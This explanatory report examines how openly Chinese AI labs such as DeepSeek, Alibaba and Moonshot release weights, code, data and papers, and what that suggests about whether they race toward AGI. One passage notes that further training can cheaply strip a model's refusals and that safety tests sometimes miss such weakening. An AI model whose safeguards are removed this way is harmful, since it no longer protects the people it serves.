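# Openness of Chinese AI labs: what they publish and release, and what it shows about their priorities

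## What are open weights, and how did Chinese labs come to release them?

Most of China's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let anyone download their large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The leading US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies that release models openly. In August, Fortune (2026) cited the models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 as examples of the trend. Some observers treat this contrast as evidence about whether China is racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The strength of that evidence depends partly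 on what a company releases when it opens a model, and on what "racing" means.

### What a download contains

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text well, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). These numbers are called weights, and they hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Stored at four bits each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard disk. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), and anyone who downloads the weights gets the resulting model without paying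 that cost.

People use a closed model through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. They see only the model's answers. The provider decides which version they get, what to charge and which requests to refuse. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but don't give them the weights. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-5 as a closed model that customers can fine-tune.

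A person with the weights needs no such permission to run the model on private machines without sending data to the developer, study its internals, adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting, or build a product on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that a downloaded model can be the user's property, while a company only lends its hosted model, on its own conditions. In practice, hardware limits which models people can run themselves. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese open models, noted that versions with around one billion parameters can run on a smartphone, while flagships with hundreds of billions or a trillion need powerful computers. Many users of an "open" model therefore still rent access from a company that hosts it, though they can choose among several hosts.

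Anyone with the weights can also modify a model's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove those refusals at little cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests sometimes missed the change.

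A developer cannot take back weights once they are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Özcan and colleagues argue that licences do not make up for this loss of control, because developers can rarely enforce them. They cite Meta, whose terms forbade military use of its open models, but whose models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway.

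Rivals also keep their copies, so releasing a strong model seems to weaken a company's competitive position. The company can't undo that release, but it can still withhold the next generation of models.

### Open-weight and open-source

The press, the companies and the Chinese government usually call these models "open source". President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Few of the models are open source in the stricter sense of the term. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained to Scientific American that people keep mixing up open weights and open source.

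The stricter meaning comes from software, where "open source" describes programs whose human-readable code anyone may read, change and pass on. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition for software, has written a counterpart for AI. Under version 1.0, an open-source AI system gives everyone the freedom to use it for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, with or without changes. To make those freedoms real the developer has to publish three things:

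- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition requires developers to share the training data that they may legally share, say where to get the rest if it is obtainable, and describe in detail whatever they cannot release. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* uses the example of medical records to explain that requiring every file would exclude whole fields from open-source AI. People often misreport this requirement. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, for instance, described the training data itself as a key element of the definition, which is somewhat more than the text asks for.

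| | Weights | Training code | Training data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Private | Private | Private | GPT-5, Claude 4 |
| Open-weight | Public | Usually private | Undisclosed, or described in part | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Open-source | Public | Public | Public where the law allows, otherwise described in detail | OLMo, Pythia |

When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and the French company Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The BigScience research project had published weights, code and data for its model BLOOM, which the Open Source Initiative thought would probably pass with a different licence.

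The best-known Chinese models belong in the middle row. Meinhardt and colleagues found that four leading families had public weights, architecture and code, but no public training data. Outsiders can therefore use and adapt these models, but they can't rebuild them or check what data they were trained on.

### The companies

Four of the main Chinese developers are startups. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou and led by its founder Liang Wenfeng, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from large technology companies and state bodies. MiniMax is another of the young companies that the Chinese press calls AI "tigers". According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), MiniMax and Moonshot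 have both built world-class models while drastically cutting computing costs.

The others are large, established companies that develop language models alongside other businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is also China's leading cloud provider, and its cloud subsidiary develops the Qwen models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models and sells cloud services abroad. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and a cloud business called Volcano Engine. Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models and operates robotaxis. Xiaomi sells smart glasses and phones, and has equipped its phones with AI agents, which are programs that operate apps for the user.

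### From Llama to DeepSeek-R1

The practice of releasing open weights began outside China. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips used to train language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there, and developers hurried to produce their own models. Young recounts that on 24 February 2023 the American company Meta released LLaMA, publishing the weights and the code that runs the model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs began by building on Llama and its architecture.

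Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen, the first of its Qwen models, on 11 April 2023, less than seven weeks after LLaMA's release. Qwen2 followed in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 on 26 December. By then specialists were following both companies closely, but DeepSeek got little attention in the wider US debate.

That changed with DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. DeepSeek published the weights under a permissive licence and, two days after the launch, a technical report giving its own account of how it built and tested the model. R1's apparent efficiency alarmed investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day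 loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that R1 and V3 appealed to users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even where a closed model was better.

R1 also shows how labs build on one another's models. The full version has 671 billion parameters, which makes it too large for most users to run. DeepSeek therefore produced smaller versions, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The students were Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek could retrain because their weights were public.

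A lab can distil a model without access to its weights, by training on outputs collected through an API. US companies say that Chinese labs have done this without permission. Anthropic has reported large-scale "distillation attacks" by three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar reports. Brookings thought that distillation might explain some of the Chinese models' performance but probably not most of it, because the method has limits and the labs' technical reports describe innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine. The dispute bears on how much Chinese labs lead with their own ideas and how much they follow others.

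R1's success put pressure on companies that had kept their models closed. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but in June 2025 the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the reversal to competition from permissively licensed models. Nothing suggests that Baidu had also changed its mind about AGI.

### Three meanings of "racing"

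People who argue over whether China is racing often mean different things by the word. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which an actor races to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to speed up its own development so that it gets there first. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. The paper also defines AGI strictly, as AI that equals the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Under other definitions, AI only has to match people in general on most tasks.

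A company can race in this way because its founders want to build AGI first. A lab may also want to build AGI without caring much who else does, or when. According to Brookings, Chinese developers talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, but Liang Wenfeng, who leads DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, are exceptions. Their companies are two of the most important publishers of open weights.

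States can also race to build AGI, usually for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The reasoning is that AGI could automate most labour and speed up science and industry, and that a lead in these areas would bring military superiority. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a major Chinese investment of that kind and noted that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. In their view, the race was between American companies.

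Chinese AI companies are ordinary commercial rivals, competing for customers, developers and revenue. Brookings describes them as racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted, and build it into phones, cars and robots. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this a race to AGI, however intense it became, because it has no finish line after which the winner dominates the losers. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race either.

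Evidence about one kind of racing may not apply to another. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its V3 model made it famous, so the absence of a state programme would not show what Liang is aiming for. A founder's talk of AGI is likewise weak evidence about Beijing's plans.

The newsletter AI Proem's *China and the US are Running a Different AI Race* links the publication of weights to a China that "isn't chasing destiny". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke use open models as a supporting point in a case that rests mostly on government policy. The argument is that a lab or state racing to AGI would guard its best models, because publishing them gives rivals for free what they would otherwise have to build. The conclusion is that China is not racing, since Chinese labs publish theirs.

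## What do Chinese labs release, and what do they keep back?

How much a rival gains from an open model depends on which parts the developer has published. After training a model, a lab has the finished weights, earlier versions of them, the software for training and running the model, an enormous collection of training text, and its own records of what worked and what it cost. Chinese labs that open their models usually publish the finished weights, the software for running them and some account of the method. They keep the training data and most of the training software private.

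### The parts of a model

Labs train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and uses tools. Most people download the post-trained weights. DeepSeek also offers the base weights of V4 Pro, its largest model, and of the smaller V4 Flash. Base weights are of little use to someone who wants a chatbot, but another company can do its own post-training on them without first undoing DeepSeek's.

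Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes separate software. On Hugging Face, DeepSeek's release of V4 Pro includes a folder of inference code and another for preparing the model's input. The company has since released a version of DeepInfer, the software behind its own online service, for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek already uses it to serve large numbers of customers, so it is more than a demonstration program. To run a working service, an operator still has to add other components, including a system for storing intermediate results and a way to spread requests across machines, according to a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

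The architecture is the plan of the model: how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one calculates. Nobody can run the weights without it, so a lab that publishes usable weights also reveals the architecture. A lab could still release a model without explaining how it was trained, but DeepSeek publishes long technical reports. Its report on V4, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers the architecture, the training settings and the engineering in enough detail for specialists to copy many of the techniques.

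Training code is scarcer. The download page for V4 Pro has no folder for it, although DeepSeek releases individual components. One, MegaMoE, lets chips exchange data while they calculate, and DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on ordinary inference work. For most of the training system, DeepSeek publishes only a description, so outsiders would have to write the code themselves.

Meinhardt and colleagues found that labs disclose least about data, and V4 fits that pattern. In its model card, a short document of basic facts about a model, DeepSeek (2026) says it pre-trained V4 on public material from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies, but doesn't name any dataset or supplier. For post-training, its researchers produced pairs of questions and answers, a small share of which may draw on what users typed. In the technical report, DeepSeek adds that the pre-training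 data exceeds 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but doesn't give the proportions.

The report's chapter on pre-training also leaves out how many chips DeepSeek used, for how long, and at what cost. Outsiders can estimate part of this. V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists largely of many small sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Of its 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens:

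6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, this comes to about 6.7 million chip-hours. The estimate leaves out post-training, abandoned runs and earlier experiments, so it is a poor guide to the model's total cost to DeepSeek.

### The flagships

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their largest models, while Alibaba has alternated between publishing and withholding its own. The table lists recent flagship models from these three companies, and from Tencent and Baidu, as of spring 2026.

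| Developer | Model | Weights | Terms, access and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | Public | MIT licence; technical report |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, 552 billion parameters | Public | MIT licence; technical report |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion parameters | Public | Moonshot's own licence; technical blog post |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Public | Download for local use and fine-tuning |
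| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Private | Subscription and Alibaba's apps |
| Tencent | Hunyuan flagships | Private | API on Tencent Cloud |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | Private | Baidu's own products |

DeepSeek has two entries because its largest model is no longer its best. DeepSeek (2026) reported at the September 2026 launch of V4.1 Flash that the model beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed with about a third of the parameters. It called V4.1 Flash the smallest model of a new family and promised a V4.1 Pro, but had not listed one among its releases by 10 November. DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, again with a technical report (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*).

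Moonshot sells access first and publishes the weights a little later. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. To limit misuse, Moonshot also held back some of the model's cybersecurity ability by removing cybersecurity data from the training material. By its own figures, the published model solves 81% of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction.

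For years, Alibaba released smaller Qwen models but kept its top tier, Max, closed. On 13 August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open Max model, as Lv (2026) reported in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max without weights. Developers could use the preview through a paid subscription, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026), and other users could use it through Alibaba's apps. Alibaba promoted the model more for how few tokens it needs to finish a task than for its size, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

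A company may also release one model and keep another closed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a standard example of an open Chinese model, but the company kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. Baidu has released older generations of Ernie but not Ernie 5.0. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, which records these cases, attributes the closures to the need for revenue.

Chinese labs are less open with video models than with language models. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, which compete with the best video generators in the world, are both proprietary. Some media models are open, though. MiniMax released the weights of an image generator, H3-Image, in November 2026, TechNode reported. A count of open language models would therefore overstate how much Chinese AI companies release, because some of their strongest products are proprietary models in other fields.

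### What the licences allow

A business that downloads a model also needs a licence, because copying and selling the model without one might infringe the developer's rights. The MIT licence removes nearly all of that risk. It lets anyone use, copy, change, pass on and sell the material, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The developer gives no warranty. DeepSeek applies these terms to V4's weights and published code, and V4.1 Flash carries the same licence, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. Customers of DeepSeek's API are under separate terms of service.

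DeepSeek chose the Apache 2.0 licence for the Ascend version of DeepInfer. It grants much the same freedoms in more legal detail. Its main addition is a patent licence, in which contributors promise not to use their patents against people who use the software. A user who sues over patents in the software loses that protection. Anyone who passes on changed files must also mark them as changed. Corporate lawyers tend to care about these provisions more than researchers do.

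Neither licence requires users to share their improvements. An American company could download V4 Pro, train it further on private data and sell the result as a closed product without paying or telling DeepSeek.

Moonshot starts from similar freedoms and adds two conditions aimed at large businesses. Its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. As Metro Libre describes the conditions:

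- a company that offers the model to others as a service, and takes in more than $20 million a year, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot;
- a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro" in its interface.

A small startup or a hospital that runs the model for its own staff would meet neither condition. A large cloud provider that wants to rent the model out would need Moonshot's consent, and such a provider could undercut Moonshot's own API. Because of these conditions, Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fail the open-source definition even if Moonshot published all its data and code.

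Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish their weights, but only Moonshot reserves a say over who can sell its model at scale. In the Chinese announcement of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek wrote that it wanted to widen deployment and invited organisations with about 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run these models) and a storage cluster to get in touch.

### What an outside team could do with DeepSeek V4 Pro

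A well-equipped engineering team outside DeepSeek that downloads V4 Pro and its technical report first needs enough memory to run the model. V4 Pro uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, but it may use different experts for the next one, so all 1.6 trillion parameters have to stay in memory. At four bits each, they take up 800 gigabytes, and some need more than four bits. Ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would have no memory left for running the model.

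With the hardware in place, running the model is fairly easy, because two widely used free programs, vLLM and SGLang, can start it with a single command. NVIDIA describes set-ups that spread V4 over more than 100 GPUs to serve many users at once. The Russian provider MWS Cloud, for example, sells access to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and processes the requests on its own infrastructure in Russia, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

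Holding the weights also protects the team from DeepSeek's product decisions. On 14 September 2026, DeepSeek began answering all API requests for V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash. Customers who had tuned their software to the older model could no longer get it from DeepSeek, but anyone with a copy of the weights could keep using it.

The team could also modify the model. DeepSeek published the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August, and two weeks later NVIDIA (2026) put its own version on Hugging Face, with the weights converted to NVIDIA's number format. The team could go further and fine-tune the finished model on legal or medical texts, or start from the base weights and do different post-training. Larger changes would need more GPUs.

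The team could also rebuild the architecture from the report. One of its new features shows how specific DeepSeek is. In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running stream of numbers. DeepSeek widened the stream to four parallel copies and let the model learn how to mix them. If X is the stream before a layer and F is the calculation inside that layer, the stream afterwards is

X′ = B·X + C·F(A·X)

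where A selects the layer's input, C spreads its output over the four copies, and B mixes the copies. V4 Pro repeats this step through 61 layers. If each B enlarges the numbers slightly, they can grow out of control by the last layer, and DeepSeek found that earlier designs of this kind often became unstable.

DeepSeek solved this by restricting B to matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and every column adds up to one. Such a matrix can only average the copies, so it can't enlarge the stream, and multiplying many of these matrices together gives another of the same kind. DeepSeek produces one by taking the exponential of each entry, which makes it positive, and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times. An experienced engineer could program this from the description.

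DeepSeek is just as exact about many training settings. It gives the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights), the maximum batch of 94.4 million tokens per step, and the sequence of training text lengths, from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It also explains how it handled sudden jumps in the model's error during training. When one occurs, the system returns to a slightly earlier point in training and, for a while, chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. A second remedy caps certain internal values at 10. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why either works. A competitor might have needed months and a lot of computing time to find these remedies itself.

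The team could not train the same model again, because it would have no list of the documents behind the 33 trillion tokens and no recipe for mixing them. If it collected its own text, it would get a different model, and could not tell whether a difference in performance came from the data or from a mistake in its code. DeepSeek designed its software to repeat calculations bit for bit, which helps its engineers trace faults, but outsiders can't use that property to check the training run without the data and the training programs. Computing power would be another obstacle, since on the estimate above, pre-training would occupy 2,000 GPUs for about 140 days even if nothing went wrong.

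Post-training would be harder still to copy. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. It then trained a single student to imitate them all. The student writes an answer, the specialists supply their own probabilities for each next token, and training reduces the gap. DeepSeek states the goal as a weighted sum:

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ)

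KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from those of a specialist, and wᵢ sets how much that specialist counts. The formula is public, but DeepSeek gives no values for wᵢ, and its V4 downloads include only the base and finished versions of Pro and Flash, not the specialists. A team reproducing the method would have to train its own specialists, with its own questions and standards for marking the answers. To train models that use software tools, it would also need many isolated practice environments, of which DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands at once on a single cluster.

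Anyone can download the current V4 Pro, but a model built by following DeepSeek's published method exactly might perform much worse. The technical report describes the preview released on 24 April. The preview scored 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, and the official August version scored 62.7, according to Lv. The August version keeps the preview's structure and adds a module that speeds up text generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, so most of the gain probably came from further training. On its page about the August version, NVIDIA still refers readers to the V4 technical report, which predates the improvement and can't explain it.

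## How much do Chinese labs publish in English, and what does that show?

DeepSeek wrote its V4 report in English, and most Chinese AI researchers use English when they want the rest of the field to read their work. This could be a sign that China is not racing, because a lab trying to beat its American rivals would seem to have little reason to explain its methods in their language. Whether it is depends on who writes the papers, what they contain and what other reasons the researchers might have for using English.

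### Conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences. The three leading ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and each accepted about a quarter of submissions in its latest completed round.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among the authors, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that China contributed more than any other region. The count used affiliations from OpenReview, the site that handles submissions. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that an author with both a university post and a company job could add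 both employers to the total.

The most detailed recent figures are for the April 2026 ICLR conference, which accepted 5,357 papers (ICLR, 2026). The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy ranked the institutions behind these papers in several ways. Mainland China was well ahead of the United States when he gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on, but the two countries were level when he split the credit for each paper among its institutions.

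Joint papers can produce a gap like this. Suppose four Chinese universities write one paper together and Stanford writes another alone. Full counting gives China four of the five counts, or 80%. Split credit gives each country one paper, or 50%.

AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) compares posters with talks, which ICLR calls oral presentations. Most authors present a poster, and only about 4% of papers earn a talk. US institutions did better among the talks.

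| ICLR 2026, by method | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Full count per institution, top 50 institutions | 44% | 32% |
| Split credit | 28.1% | 28.3% |
| Affiliations on posters | about 40% | about 30% |
| Affiliations on talks | about 30% | about 40% |

The first two rows, from Lopushanskyy, cover only mainland China. They may not be strictly comparable because the 44% is a share of the 50 largest contributors, while the split-credit figures seem to cover a wider group.

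ICML accepted 6,552 papers for its July 2026 conference, but its fact sheet doesn't break them down by country (ICML, 2026). For the 2025 conference, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 543 affiliations with Google, 473 with Tsinghua, 286 with Peking University and 273 with Stanford.

Universities account for most of the Chinese total. SuanNi, in *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five*, credits Chinese institutions with 5,000 papers at ICLR. This figure must count a joint paper once for each institution, because the figures for all regions add up to more than 12,500, over twice the number of papers accepted. Of the 5,000, 3,754 came from universities and research institutes and 1,246, about a quarter, from companies. Alibaba had 137 and ByteDance 124. The company ranking also includes Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, with 130, so the true company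 share may be a little lower.

A Tsinghua professor's paper on neural networks doesn't show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek is trying to reach AGI first. Company papers are also a poor guide to how open a company is. The South China Morning Post places Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent alongside Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google in the ICLR rankings, but Tencent keeps its Hunyuan flagships closed and Google keeps its best models closed.

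### Technical reports

Companies usually describe their main models in technical reports, which they post on Hugging Face next to the weights or on arXiv, a free online archive without peer review. This is much faster than publishing at a conference. Researchers submit papers to NeurIPS in May for a meeting in December, and by then a new model may already have a successor. DeepSeek released its R1 report together with the weights and put it on arXiv two days later. Some companies are less formal, such as Moonshot, which described Kimi K3.1 Pro in a blog post.

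A company can publish a technical report without outside review. Readers can test the published weights, but they mostly have to take the company's word for how it trained the model and how much that cost. A training method is easier to check because other researchers can try it on their own models, as they did with one of DeepSeek's methods.

### How GRPO works and who uses it

In February 2024, almost a year before R1, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, an English paper about a small model for mathematics. It introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

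A score is more useful with something to compare it to. A correct answer to an easy question teaches a model little, while a correct answer to a hard one may come from a line of reasoning worth repeating. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate what score to expect. This second model, known as a critic or value model, is typically as large as the one in training, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO does without it and compares the model's answers with one another:

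1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training system subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives each answer its "advantage".
4. The system adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

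In symbols, the advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model's four answers are 408, 398, 418 and 406. Only 408 is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433.

- The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

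Training now favours the reasoning that led to 408. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one, and the system needs no critic to estimate how hard the question is. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison, so the method works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

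GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek writes the quantity that training tries to maximise as the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·KL(model ‖ reference)

ρᵢ is the probability the updated model gives answer i, divided by the probability the model gave it before the update. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the system gains nothing extra from raising the probability of 408 by more than 20%. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek also used KL in training V4.

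GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO also uses less memory than PPO because it keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three. But developers using GRPO often have to generate far more answers per question.

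Researchers at Meta used GRPO in their SWE-RL project to train a model to fix software bugs. Their reward program compared each proposed fix with the one programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in the human-checked version of SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this was the best result at the time for a medium-sized model. By 2026, researchers were treating GRPO as background knowledge. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in an appendix, with the same right-or-wrong scoring as in the example above.

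Meta could use the method without dealing with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had benefited from Meta in the same way when it distilled R1 into Llama models. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, described a similar exchange in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). He said that Western researchers invented the architecture behind today's models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have changed other industry practices.

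Publishing GRPO probably reduced DeepSeek's lead, because the method makes training cheaper for everyone. But the loss was limited, since competitors still needed many suitable questions, a reliable way to mark the answers, and the chips to run the training.

### What peer review added to the R1 paper

DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to the journal Nature, which published a revised version on 17 September 2025. Nature called R1 the first major large language model to go through formal peer review, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

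The new version disclosed more than the January report had. Its supplementary material gave a training cost for the first time, $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* adds that the final run took 80 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, those roughly 41,000 chip-hours would have cost around $82,000, so the $294,000 presumably includes other stages of R1's training. It excludes the base model, so citing it alone as the price of R1 is misleading.

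The review also led DeepSeek to add material on safety tests and on data contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data and inflate a model's scores. DeepSeek stated that R1 had not learned by copying other models' reasoning, but acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web. Readers can't confirm these statements, which bear on the dispute over distillation, because DeepSeek has not published the training data.

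Two of the reviewers welcomed the result. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, called it "a very welcome precedent" and said outsiders will struggle to judge the risks of AI systems if developers don't share how they make them. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms. He also told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, questions the paper's claims about novelty and cost as well as the review itself, and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

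The Nature paper is good evidence that DeepSeek was willing to answer outside experts' questions, but weaker evidence about whether it was racing to build AGI first. Nature published it eight months after DeepSeek released the weights and the original report, so competitors already had the most useful parts. A paper in Nature also brings prestige, which a lab might want whether or not it was racing.

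### What the use of English shows

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of labs that are not racing would publish in English, and that 90% of racing labs would too. Someone who initially thought a lab was equally likely to be racing or not should, on learning that it publishes in English, raise the probability that it is not racing from 50% to only about 51%.

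The two percentages are probably close in reality, because English is the working language of the field. All three leading conferences use it, and a paper in Chinese would reach few of the foreign researchers who might cite it. Chinese institutions have also rewarded English publication. Before March 2026, researchers applying for project money from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential government-affiliated body, could list a new NeurIPS paper as a representative achievement. Companies also recruit at conferences. KrASIA described one with offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing whose recruiters at NeurIPS spoke English and Chinese.

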